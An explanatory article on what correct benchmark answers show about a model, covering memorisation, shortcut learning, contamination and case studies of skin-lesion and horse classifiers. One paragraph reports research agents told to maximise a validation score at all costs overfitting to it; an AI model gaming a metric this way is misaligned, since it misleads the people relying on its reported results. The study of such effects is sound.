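# Correct benchmark answers and what a model has actually learned

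## What a correct answer can and cannot show

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that researchers use to score and compare machine-learning models. Each item pairs an input, such as a question, a photograph or a programming task, with an agreed correct answer, and the score is usually the percentage of items that a model gets right. Benchmarks cover tasks such as recognising objects in photographs, diagnosing disease, solving school mathematics and repairing software. Companies quote the results when they release a model, and researchers use them to decide which methods work.

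A high score does not prove that a model has the ability in the benchmark's name, though readers often take it as proof. A correct answer earns the same mark whether the model has learned the relationship that the item tests, has memorized the item, or relies on a feature that happens to go with the right answer.

### Training and scoring

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training repeatedly gives it examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. An image classifier trains on labeled photographs. A language model trains first on a vast body of text, by predicting the next word or fragment of a word, and then usually on instructions and worked problems. The procedure doesn't specify how the network should reach the right output, so any internal arrangement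 that lowers the error will do.

Researchers hold some data back to test whether a trained model works beyond its training examples. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, divide a benchmark into a prediction problem, a dataset with separate training and evaluation parts, a scoring metric and a public leaderboard. They trace the format to DARPA, the American defence research agency, which adopted it in the late 1980s after years of grand promises from the AI researchers it funded. In the MNIST benchmark, for example, the task is to identify handwritten digits in small images, and current methods get about 99.87% right.

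What a score estimates has an exact definition. For a model f and n evaluation items with inputs xᵢ and answers yᵢ, the error on the benchmark is

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where, in the simplest case, ℓ is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. The quantity of interest is R(f), the model's average error over the whole population from which the items came. R̂ is a sound estimate of R, according to Freiesleben and Zezulka, if the items are independent of the model, if they are independent draws from a single distribution, and if there are enough of them. Sample size is easy to check: a model that gets 90 of 100 items right has a standard error of three percentage points, so 90 and 93 are hardly different scores. Independence from the model is harder, because it means that nobody used the evaluation items in building it.

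Moritz Hardt writes in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* that statistical theory called for locking test sets away, and machine-learning researchers put them on the internet instead. This did surprisingly little harm while models trained on known datasets. But language models train on text from across the web, and the people who evaluate them generally do not know whether that text included the test.

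### Three routes to the same answer

The target relationship is the link between input and answer that a test is meant to measure, such as that between a skin lesion's appearance and cancer. A model that has learned this relationship answers correctly for the reason the test's designer intended.

Memorisation means producing the answer by recalling a stored item instead of working it out from the input. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) ties it to near-exact reproduction, which typically survives only small changes of wording. Storing an answer is not a defect in itself. The paper quotes a multiple-choice question about the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Nobody can derive the name "appeal to ignorance" from the question, so recall is what the item is meant to test. Memorisation is a problem when a correct answer is taken to show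 that the model can work something out, but the model has only stored the answer.

A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the data but isn't part of the relationship the model is meant to learn. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the general account, grouping under one name failures that researchers had previously described separately. Its toy example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star is at the top right or bottom left, and every moon is at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the experimenters move the shapes to other corners, its accuracy falls to that of random guessing because it had learned to classify the pictures by position.

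At least three rules would have passed the ordinary test: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. No number of additional pictures from the same source could have distinguished between these rules. The type of network also mattered, because a convolutional network, which processes all parts of an image alike, could not have used position in this way.

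Larger systems also reached correct answers through shortcuts. Classifiers that recognised cows on grass failed to recognise them at the beach. A network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to identify the hospital, in part from a metal token on the scan, and based much of its prediction on how common pneumonia was there. Skin lesion classifiers can similarly rely on a ruler beside the lesion. Most of this evidence concerns image classifiers and early language models of the 2010s, so it is weak evidence of how often current systems take shortcuts.

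Geirhos and colleagues concluded from it that researchers should not credit a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain its results equally well. This is a sensible default, but sceptics should also name the shortcut they suspect and the test that would expose it, because otherwise no result could count against their suspicion.

### Three problems that share the name overfitting

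Overfitting, in its oldest sense, means fitting the training data so closely that the model reproduces accidental features of its examples and does badly on new ones. A held-out test reveals this because the score drops. Adaptive overfitting and exposure are a bigger problem for anyone reading a leaderboard because both raise the score.

Adaptive overfitting comes from reusing a test set. Researchers are supposed to use the test data once, at the end, but in practice thousands of people score their models on the same items, then keep and build on whatever does well, and some of it does well by luck. Imagine 1,000 models that would each get 90% right in the long run, with independent errors. On a test of 100 items, the highest score would most likely be 98. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork et al., 2014) sets out the problem formally and points to Kaggle's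 data-science contests, where scores on an unused final test set often revealed significant overfitting to the public one.

Choosing models by their test-set scores has turned out to inflate those scores less than feared. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, define this inflation as the gap between a model's average error on the test points and its expected error on the full distribution, and they cite a follow-up study of a hundred Kaggle contests that found little of it. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, deliberately tuned models on the test set to measure the effect. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks, trying 30 randomly chosen combinations of settings (learning rate, random seed and so on) in each run, and compared the model that did best on separate validation data with the one that did best on the test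 set. Choosing on the test set added between 0.08 and 0.18 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and at most 2.8 points on any benchmark. In 35 of 40 cases the average gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, and the ranking of models barely changed. They acknowledge that random search is a weak way to exploit a test set, so a determined competitor might gain more.

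Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, argue that models overfit so little to test sets because hardly any information passes from the test set into the model. If the feedback from n items could have led to at most M different models, then with probability 1 − δ the gap between measured and true error is at most √(ln(2M/δ)/2n) for all of them. Because the bound depends on the logarithm of M, it can stay small even when M is huge. They had AI agents do machine-learning research and told them after each attempt only whether it beat the best so far. Fifty attempts with seven improvements allow about 14 million possible histories, yet with 5,000 items the bound on the gap at the seventh improvement is only 4.7 percentage points. When they gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the agents did overfit,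 and at 38 of 102 checkpoints the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data.

Exposure, or contamination, is the presence of test items, their answers or close rewordings in the training data. In the most extreme case, Fregonara and colleagues trained their models directly on the test data. Every model then reached 100% on both image benchmarks, including small networks that had scored between 54% and 65% on one of them. This made the scores meaningless, whereas selecting models by their test score had inflated results by about a point.

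*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) illustrates the problem with two students who both score 92%, one of whom had the answer key. The paper uses "contamination" to mean more than leaked test items. It includes training on the document behind a question, on news of the event the model was to predict, or on many items of the same pattern, as well as finding the answer during the test. A private test set rules out only the leak of the items themselves. The usual filters can also miss reworded items, because they search for matching text. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the training corpus of Olmo, a language model with public training data, contained reworded versions of 76% of the test items in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and of all those in MBPP,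 a set of basic Python exercises.

A model exposed to a benchmark item during training may still work out the answer rather than recall it. Exposure therefore does not establish memorisation, which depends on how the model produces its answer and not only on what was in its training data.

### What a correct answer is worth as evidence

Suppose a benchmark has 100 public questions, each asking for the sum of two two-digit numbers and giving four options. One program adds the numbers. A second looks up the answer in a table of the 100 questions and guesses if the question isn't there. A third always picks the largest option, which works because the test's author happened to make all the wrong options too small.

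| Program | Public items (of 100) | Fresh items, same recipe (of 100) | Fresh items, right answer at a random rank (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the numbers | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Looks the question up | 100 | about 25 | about 25 |
| Picks the largest option | 100 | 100 | about 25 |

The three programs score the same on the public items. The lookup table fails on new items because it cannot contain their answers, so researchers have rewritten several public tests with new questions. The program that picks the largest option still passes these tests, and fails only when someone writes items in which size no longer predicts the correct answer.

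Under Bayes' rule, the odds between two explanations after an observation equal the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of the observation's probabilities under the two explanations. Models make occasional mistakes, so suppose a model that works out the sum answers correctly with probability 0.95. If a model that has stored a public item also answers it correctly with probability 0.95, the ratio is 0.95/0.95 = 1, so a correct answer doesn't change the odds, even if it is repeated across a hundred such items.

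A stored table doesn't help with a fresh item, so a model that relies on one has a 0.25 probability of answering correctly, the rate of guessing. Each correct answer therefore multiplies the odds that the model is adding by 0.95/0.25 = 3.8, and five independent ones multiply them by 3.8⁵, or about 790. A sceptic who began at ten to one against adding would end at about 79 to one in favour. A wrong answer has probability 0.05 if the model adds and 0.75 if it guesses, so it divides the odds by 15, slightly more than cancelling two correct answers.

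This calculation assumes that the items are independent and that the rival explanation gives a correct answer a probability of 0.25. Five rewordings of one question are not independent, and if a model that answers one correctly will answer them all correctly, the five answers together multiply the odds by only 3.8. The 0.25 may also be too low. Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on reworded duplicates raised accuracy on held-out items of the same benchmark by up to 22 percentage points, while the gains mostly did not carry over to related benchmarks. If such training raises the probability under the rival explanation to 0.6, five correct answers multiply the odds by about 10 instead of 790. If the rival explanation is a shortcut that is also present in the fresh items, the ratio returns to 1.

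### What counts as having learned a relationship

A usable standard has to cover both behaviour and mechanism. A model has learned a relationship if its answers change correctly when the relevant part of the input changes, stay the same when an irrelevant part changes, and come from an internal computation that uses the quantities the answer depends on. For the sum 47 + 38, replacing 47 with 48 should change the answer from 85 to 86, while reversing the order of the numbers or putting the sum in a story about apples should leave it at 85. The model should also represent the digits and the carry internally, and altering those values should change the answer accordingly. Researchers can test this with methods such as activation patching, which replaces an internal value from one run with the value from another.

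The behavioural half of the standard is much older than machine learning. Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on her 2025 NeurIPS lecture, retells the story of Clever Hans, a German horse that tapped out answers to arithmetic problems with his hoof. Experts examined him in 1904 and declared the ability genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when Hans could not see the questioner's face. By 1907, Pfungst had worked out that the horse was reading faces. This field calls his method a counterfactual test, which changes one thing in the input and checks whether the answer changes as the target relationship requires.

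The requirement about internal computation exists because a large enough lookup table could pass any finite list of behavioural tests. It is also the hardest requirement to check. Outsiders cannot inspect the parameters of most leading commercial models, so they tend to rely on what a model writes about its own method. Mitchell and her collaborators tested reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, on ConceptARC, a set of puzzles that require inferring how one coloured grid turns into another, and had each model state the rule it had applied. When the models' grids were correct, the stated rule was the intended one about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. This suggests that a model can reach a correct answer through an unintended rule, but the evidence is indirect because the stated rule may not be the one that produced the grid. Nwadike and colleagues propose checking written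 reasoning by altering a step that matters and seeing whether the final answer changes accordingly. If it does not, the written reasoning is weak evidence about the computation.

None of this settles whether a model reasons, because the meaning of "reasoning" is contested. Nwadike and colleagues define it as a search through intermediate concepts in which both the next step and the stopping point depend on what the search has found so far. They also discuss rival views, including one that genuine reasoning needs an internal model of the world in which a system can simulate and plan. Two people can therefore agree on every test result for a model and still disagree about whether it reasons. The standard above avoids this dispute by considering one named relationship at a time. It also allows for degrees, since a model might add four-digit numbers correctly and fail on forty-digit ones.

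Evidence that a model has memorised answers does not prove that it lacks the skill. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on 40,000 four-digit sums. They gave 5% of the sums a wrong answer, which a network can reproduce only by memorising it. The trained networks almost always gave the false answers to the corrupted sums and the correct answers to sums they had never seen.

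Partway through training, the networks gave the true answer to almost all the corrupted sums, although the training data had never contained it. Only later did they switch to the false one. Even then, Du and colleagues could read the true answer off a middle layer about half the time, before the last layer overrode it. The networks had learned to recall the false answers on top of their existing mechanism for addition. These were tiny networks on an artificial task, and a larger model may work differently. Still, the result shows that one model can both memorise answers and have the skill to work them out, so which of the two a correct answer reflects has to be judged item by item.

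### Whether the test measures what its name promises

Suppose a model passes all these checks on school arithmetic. Whether that makes it good at "mathematical reasoning" depends on the test as well as the model. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1950s as construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it claims to measure. A construct is a quantity, such as intelligence, that nobody can measure directly the way they measure height. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two classic criteria to AI. Scores on different benchmarks for the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and they should track each other more closely than they track scores for other abilities (discriminant validity).

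Freiesleben and Zezulka treat validity as a property of the conclusion drawn from a test, not of the test itself. They write this as M(F) ∧ A → I, where M(F) is the measured scores of a set of models F, A is a set of further assumptions, and I is the inference that the scores and assumptions together support. The same score can therefore support the claim that a model will solve other problems of the same kind but fail to support the claim that it reasons logically, because the larger claim needs more assumptions, and those assumptions need evidence.

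Papers that introduce benchmarks often give no evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that each presented a language-model benchmark. Keyword searches, an automatic screen and 29 expert reviewers selected them from 46,114 papers published at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences from 2018 to 2024. Of the 445, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Exact matching against a stored answer was part of the scoring in 81.3% and the only method in 40.7%. Exact matching records only whether an answer is right, so it does not show how the model reached it.

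The review leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, and one reviewer did the main coding for most papers. Two people read 46 of the papers, and their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement. An error of a few points in any of the percentages would not change the review's overall findings much.

Bean and colleagues also examine in detail GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics word problems meant to test multi-step mathematical reasoning. An answer counts as correct if it exactly matches the stored one. They judge the benchmark generally valid for grade-school mathematics, though they think contamination has probably contributed to the rise in scores over the years. They object to the broader claim by GSM8K's creators that the problems probe informal reasoning. The creators attribute the difficulty to reading comprehension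 and logical reasoning together, but the benchmark does not measure the two separately or establish how far success at such problems extends to logical reasoning in general.

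## Rulers and ink in photographs of skin lesions

The best-known shortcut in medical AI is using rulers in photographs to predict skin cancer. Skin cancer classifiers work from clinical images, taken with an ordinary camera, or dermoscopic images, taken through a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier that doctors use to examine skin. The hardest task is usually to tell melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer, from a harmless mole. Neural networks have matched experienced dermatologists at this on several image sets. But the photographs often also contain rulers, surgical ink, hairs, gel bubbles or colour charts, and a network can use any of these if it helps to predict the diagnosis.

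### The 2018 letter

The ruler example comes from *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018), a short letter from Stanford commenting on two other letters about the promise and pitfalls of skin lesion classifiers. Narla and colleagues remarked that their algorithm seemed more likely to call a lesion malignant when the photograph included a ruler. They attributed this to their dataset, in which images with rulers more often showed malignant lesions. They made the observation in passing and did not base it on an experiment that added or removed rulers.

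Retellings often claim more than the letter does. In the strongest version, the celebrated network that Esteva and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2017 as diagnosing skin cancer at the level of dermatologists turned out to be detecting rulers instead. The letter and the *Nature* paper share three authors, which may be why the two became linked. But the letter describes only a tendency. A network could have that tendency and still get most of its accuracy from the lesion, and the letter doesn't estimate how much of any published score came from rulers.

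Rulers are associated with cancer in these photographs because doctors measure the lesions that worry them. Melanomas tend to be larger than harmless moles, and a diameter of 6 mm is a common warning threshold, so doctors have little reason to measure a lesion that is obviously harmless. Ink may be associated with cancer for a similar reason. Surgeons mark a lesion before they cut it out, and *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* mentions a theoretical risk that doctors outline the more suspicious-looking lesions. In both cases, the network can use the ruler or ink as a sign that a doctor already suspected cancer.

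How strongly a ruler or ink mark predicts malignancy depends on the collection of images, and may differ between hospitals. In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models*, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) labelled seven kinds of artefact by hand, including rulers and ink, in 3,466 dermoscopic images. The images came from a teaching atlas and from the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), the main public source of such photographs. Individual artefacts correlated only modestly with malignancy.

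### The same lesions with and without ink

Testing whether a classifier reacts to a mark requires two images of the same lesion that differ only in the mark. Winkler, Fink and colleagues at Heidelberg University made such pairs for *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019). They ran images of 23 melanomas and 107 benign moles, with and without violet surgical ink, through a network approved as a medical device in Europe. The network wrongly flagged 17 of the moles as melanoma without ink and 58 with it, which raised the share of moles misclassified by 38 percentage points.

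Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) did the same for rulers in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*. They digitally overlaid scale bars from different manufacturers on images of 130 lesions, again 23 melanomas and 107 moles, which gave six sets with bars and one without. They tested Moleanalyzer-pro, a commercial classifier trained on more than 150,000 images. Four of the six bars sharply increased false alarms, and with the worst of them the classifier flagged every mole.

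Sensitivity is the share of melanomas that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of benign moles that it does not flag.

| Images | Melanomas flagged (of 23) | Moles cleared (of 107) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, no ink | 22 | 90 | 95.7% | 84.1% |
| 2019, surgical ink | 23 | 49 | 100% | 45.8% |
| 2021, no scale bar | 20 | 94 | 87.0% | 87.9% |
| 2021, mildest of the four harmful bars | 20 to 22 | 47 | 87.0% to 95.7% | 43.9% |
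| 2021, worst bar | 20 to 22 | 0 | 87.0% to 95.7% | 0% |

Sensitivity stayed high because the marks mostly raised scores, and a melanoma that the classifier already flags stays flagged when its score rises. But the classifier also flagged more harmless moles. In the 2019 test, 22 of the 39 lesions it flagged without ink were melanomas, compared with 23 of the 81 it flagged with ink. With only 23 melanomas, neither study could have detected a small change in sensitivity.

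Both measures depend on a cut-off. The classifier gives each image a score between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the score above which an image counts as melanoma. The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen melanoma gets a higher score than a randomly chosen mole, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

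Suppose a model gives two melanomas scores of 0.7 and 0.5, and three moles scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The melanoma has the higher score in five of the six pairs of one melanoma and one mole, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. With a cut-off of 0.4, sensitivity is 2/2 and specificity is 2/3. Suppose a ruler in every photograph then adds 0.2 to each score. The order of the scores doesn't change, so the AUC is still 0.83, but a second mole now crosses the cut-off and specificity drops to 1/3.

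This is how four scale bars could reduce specificity in the Heidelberg test while only two significantly reduced the AUC. The AUC was 0.953 without a bar, and 0.848 and 0.520 with those two. Where the AUC did not fall significantly, a higher cut-off would restore much of the lost specificity if every image contained the same bar. In a clinic that photographs some lesions with a ruler and others without, no single cut-off would suit both. With the bar that reduced the AUC to 0.520, the classifier could hardly tell melanomas from moles, so no cut-off would have helped.

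### Reacting to a ruler and relying on one

A classifier that relied only on rulers would do no better than chance on images without any. The Heidelberg classifier reached an AUC of 0.953 on such images, so it was using information from the skin. It also kept its specificity with two of the six scale bars, which suggests that it reacted to particular designs rather than to rulers in general. The evidence therefore supports the weaker claim that the classifier reacts to rulers, not that it relies on them alone. With the worst bars, however, the reaction was strong enough to nearly override the information from the lesion, so the distinction matters little for a patient photographed next to one of them.

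In *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features*, Reimers, Penzel and colleagues (2021) looked for direct evidence that classifiers use the medical criteria. Dermatologists check for melanoma with the ABCD rule, which scores a lesion's asymmetry, border, number of colours and number of distinct structures visible under the dermatoscope. Heat maps of important image regions are little help here, because asymmetry is not located in any one region.

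Reimers and colleagues test whether a network uses a feature, such as asymmetry, by comparing lesions that have the same true diagnosis. In any decent classifier, asymmetry and the prediction will be associated because both are associated with melanoma. The researchers therefore check whether the two still depend on each other once the diagnosis is fixed. If the more asymmetrical melanomas get higher scores than the other melanomas, the diagnosis cannot explain the difference, and they infer that the network uses asymmetry. They apply three statistical tests of dependence and accept the majority result.

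The researchers examined 23 cases, made up of 15 networks built to one successful recipe and the eight outputs of an ensemble modelled on the winner of the 2019 ISIC challenge. To check the method, they included four features that should hardly matter, such as the lesion's angle in the picture. The majority vote wrongly indicated that such a feature was used in only 2 of the 92 combinations of case and feature. Of the 15 networks, all nine trained to spot melanoma used asymmetry and border, while the six trained to spot seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth that the ABCD rule was not designed for, used neither. Only 6 of the 23 cases used the number of colours.

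The same tests found that 20 of the 23 classifiers used the patient's age, which a network can partly guess from the skin, and 22 used coloured patches beside the lesion. So these classifiers had learned part of what dermatologists look for, along with other cues. The tests did not cover rulers.

The method may be wrong about the patches. Over 9,000 images in the archive come from a study of moles in children, and many of these have large coloured patches next to the mole. If children's moles also look more clearly harmless, a network that ignored the patches would still give those images lower scores, and the test would wrongly count the patches as used. To show whether a network uses the patches, an experiment must change the patch and leave the mole alone.

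### Colour charts and the limits of held-out images

Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) did that experiment in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*. The patches are colour calibration charts. In the ISIC images they used, 8,973 of 19,298 benign lesions had a chart and none of the 2,506 malignant lesions did, so a chart always meant the lesion was benign. The researchers trained a standard network, VGG16, on a random 80% of the images, then altered images from the remaining 20%, adding charts to some and removing them from others.

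The researchers first removed the charts from benign images and used a second network to fill the gaps with realistic skin. On these images, specificity fell from 99.9% to 78.8%. The classifier still labelled most of the moles benign, so it could recognise a harmless lesion without the chart.

Nauta and colleagues then pasted charts into 361 images of malignant lesions, leaving out any in which the chart covered part of the lesion. Sensitivity fell from 88.6% to 19.1%. To check whether the charts had hidden something useful in the surrounding skin, they also filled the same areas with artificial skin. The large drop did not appear, so the chart itself had caused it. This error is more dangerous than the false alarms that rulers cause, which may lead to unnecessary biopsies, because a missed melanoma can kill.

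An ordinary test on the held-out 20% could not have exposed the problem, just as new pictures with the old layout could not reveal that the earlier network told stars from moons by position. Charts were as strongly associated with benign diagnoses in the test images as in the training images, so a rule that used them to reduce training errors would reduce test errors too.

Specificity was 75.0% on the full test set but fell to 53.7% when Nauta and colleagues left out the images with charts. They point out that images with charts may be easier to classify, so the shortcut may not explain the whole drop. Whatever the cause, a clinic that doesn't use the charts should not expect 75% specificity.

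### Classifying lesions that the network cannot see

Another approach is to hide the lesion and test how well a network does with the rest of the image. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) did this in stages with 2,594 ISIC images in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*. They first blacked out the lesion but left its outline visible, then covered the outline with a black box, and finally enlarged the box so that it usually covered at least 70% of the image and no longer showed the lesion's size. At each stage, they trained a new network on the altered images and tested it on held-out images altered in the same way.

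With the largest box, the AUC was still 0.711. A network given completely blank images scored 0.5, as it should. In 2020 Bissoto and colleagues repeated the experiment after replacing everything outside the lesion or box with the average of the training images, which removed rulers, hair and skin tone from the background.

| What the network saw | AUC, real background | AUC, averaged background |
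|---|---|---|
| Whole lesion | 0.863 | 0.815 |
| Outline of the lesion only | 0.773 | 0.727 |
| Black box over the lesion | 0.771 | 0.670 |
| Box covering about 70% of the image | 0.711 | 0.598 |

The 2019 paper compares its results with an AUC of 0.67 for 157 German dermatologists, which has helped make the experiment famous. The comparison is poor because the dermatologists had judged a different set of 100 images, so it does not show that a network given images without the lesion outperforms a doctor who can see it.

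Bolelli, Lumetti and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the ABCDE Rule in Convolutional Neural Networks*, object to the experiment. A box drawn to fit a lesion reveals the lesion's size, and larger lesions are more often malignant. They used the share of the image that the box covers as the melanoma score, without a neural network, and got an AUC of 0.715. Even when they forced every box to cover at least 70% of the image, the AUC was 0.622. They conclude that the claims of strong bias in the ISIC data rest on an inconsistent analysis.

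The objection is right about the box but does not account for the whole result. With the background averaged away, leaving little except the size and position of the box, the network scored 0.598, close to what Bolelli and colleagues got from box size on a different selection of images. With the real background it scored 0.711. Something in the visible margin therefore added about 0.11, which box size cannot explain.

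The networks may have used something other than rulers. Skin around a lesion can carry legitimate information, such as sun damage, and Bissoto and colleagues think that subtle differences between cameras or clinics are a likelier source of bias than the artefacts they labelled. Hiding the lesion also doesn't show how much a network trained on whole images relies on the surroundings. The networks in this test trained on images without lesions, so they had to find other clues. A network trained on whole images may make little use of the same clues.

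### Attempts to remove the bias

The simplest remedy is to keep the marks out of the photograph. Winkler and colleagues advise against including scale bars in images meant for a classifier unless something counteracts their effect. In the 2019 ink study, cropping the images to exclude the ink raised specificity to 97.2%, higher than on the unmarked originals. But cropping requires an experienced dermatologist, who has to avoid cutting away useful skin, and it cannot remove a ruler that lies across the lesion.

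Nauta and colleagues tried cleaning the training data instead. They painted skin over every chart and retrained the classifier. It no longer needed charts to recognise benign lesions. Specificity on those images was 99.9% with the charts and 99.3% without. But pasting a chart next to a malignant lesion still cut sensitivity from 83.9% to 51.2%. This may be because the new training images contained no charts, and networks can behave unpredictably on inputs unlike their training data. Removing an object from the training data stops a network from learning to associate it with a diagnosis, but doesn't teach the network to ignore it.

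Unlearning methods try to do that by attaching a second classifier to the network's internal features and training it to detect the artefact, such as a ruler. This classifier's training signal goes back into the main network with its sign reversed, which pushes the network towards features that predict the diagnosis but not the presence of a ruler.

In 2020 Bissoto and colleagues applied one such method to seven artefacts at once. They tested it on "trap" data, in which artefacts go with cancer in the training images and with harmless lesions in the test images, so a network that depends on artefacts should fail. For a small network, the AUC on the trap test rose from 0.447 to 0.514, which is still about chance. Averaging out the background did better, at 0.624. On ordinary clinical photographs from the teaching atlas, the unlearning method raised the AUC modestly, from 0.658 to 0.682. Bissoto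 and colleagues concluded that current methods were not ready.

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021), in *Skin Deep Unlearning*, got better results by treating one artefact at a time. They had no access to the commercial classifier, so they deliberately trained a biased network. They removed benign lesions with rulers from the training data and duplicated the malignant ones with rulers many times. The resulting network had an AUC of 0.999 on the plain Heidelberg images and 0.831 on the same lesions with rulers added. The best of three unlearning methods raised the AUC on the ruler images to 0.958 without lowering it on the plain ones. For ink, a different method worked best and raised the AUC from 0.902 to 0.957.

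Unlearning could therefore reverse most of the damage, but the setting suited it. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei knew which artefact caused the bias because they had put it there, and they had labels for it in the training images. The methods need such labels, which nobody can supply for an unnoticed cue. When they used the same methods to remove traces of the camera, with image size as a proxy for the camera, the results depended on the network and the test set. On a set of Korean clinical photographs, one method raised the AUC from 0.768 to 0.857 with one network and lowered it from 0.704 to 0.617 with another.

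### Images from other hospitals

Testing on images from another hospital can catch shortcuts nobody has thought of, because a cue peculiar to one hospital is unlikely to predict the same thing at the next. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee showed this for chest X-rays in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (2021). Early COVID-19 datasets often took their positive scans from one source and their negative scans from another, so any sign of a scan's source also indicated the diagnosis. Networks trained on such data were highly accurate on held-out scans from the same sources but much less accurate on scans from new hospitals.

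Bolelli and colleagues ran a recent and much larger test on skin lesions. They trained two networks from the ensemble that won the 2020 ISIC challenge and tested them on 25,849 images that the University Hospital of Modena collected between 2003 and 2019. Artefacts are rare in this collection. Rulers appear in 7% of the images, ink in 1.9% and coloured patches in none. The better network's AUC was 0.967 on held-out ISIC images and 0.798 on the Modena images. With a cut-off of 0.5, its sensitivity fell from 71.8% to 50.4%, so it missed about half of the melanomas in the Modena images.

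Bolelli and colleagues call this performance satisfactory and recommend further training on local images before any clinical use. An AUC of 0.798 on images with few rulers and no charts is good evidence that the network had learned something about lesions themselves. The fall from 0.967 could be due to the loss of shortcuts or to differences in cameras, lighting or the mix of patients, and a test at another hospital cannot separate these causes.

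They also tried to find out which medical features the networks depend on, by training and testing on ISIC images with one feature removed. Hiding the border, removing the colour or making the lesion symmetrical lowered the better network's AUC only slightly, to between 0.945 and 0.961. They take this to mean that the networks learn several medically relevant features and can use the others when one is missing. But a network that used background artefacts instead would score about the same, and they acknowledge that they cannot distinguish the two explanations from the scores alone. They use heat maps to do so, but concede that these are open to subjective interpretation.

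## A copyright tag on photographs of horses

Heat maps did not settle which features the skin-cancer networks used, but a few years earlier they had revealed that a classifier with a good score on horses recognised some of them by a photographer's copyright tag. A heat map, which is a form of input attribution, colours each part of an image by how much it contributed to a classifier's output. The horse photographs came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in which classifiers have to recognise 20 kinds of object, including horses, boats and sofas. Researchers had used the benchmark for almost a decade, and nobody had suspected the shortcut.

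### Two classifiers with almost the same score

Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) first reported the tag in *Analyzing Classifiers*. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) took the analysis further in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. Sebastian Lapuschkin had published the earlier paper under the name Bach.

Both papers compare a Fisher vector classifier, a method from the generation before deep learning, with a deep neural network. The Fisher vector classifier measures small patterns of light and dark all over the picture, condenses them into one long list of numbers, and takes a weighted sum of the list. The neural network trained first on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and then on PASCAL VOC images.

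The score is average precision. A classifier ranks the test images by how strongly it rates each one as "horse", and it gets 100% if every picture with a horse ranks above every picture without one.

| Class | Fisher vector classifier | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% |
| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% |
| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% |
| Mean of all 20 classes | 59.99% | 72.12% |

On horses, the network and the Fisher vector model scored about a point apart. The network's heat map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's highlighted the lower left corner of the photograph, which contained a small text tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, in both the training and test images, because they came from the same online collection.

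Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the suspicion by editing pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a green meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it "horse". These tests used single images, but across the test set, too, the Fisher vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged pictures than in untagged ones, while the network did about equally well on both.

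Lapuschkin and colleagues' claim that the classifier relied "mainly" on the tag is too strong for the class as a whole. A rule that looked only for the tag could find at most a fifth of the horses, far too few for an average precision of 80%. Many of the other horse photographs came from jumping tournaments, and in those the classifier used the hurdles. The researchers also expected it to fail on horses outside the benchmark, which is plausible, but they did not test it on photographs from another source.

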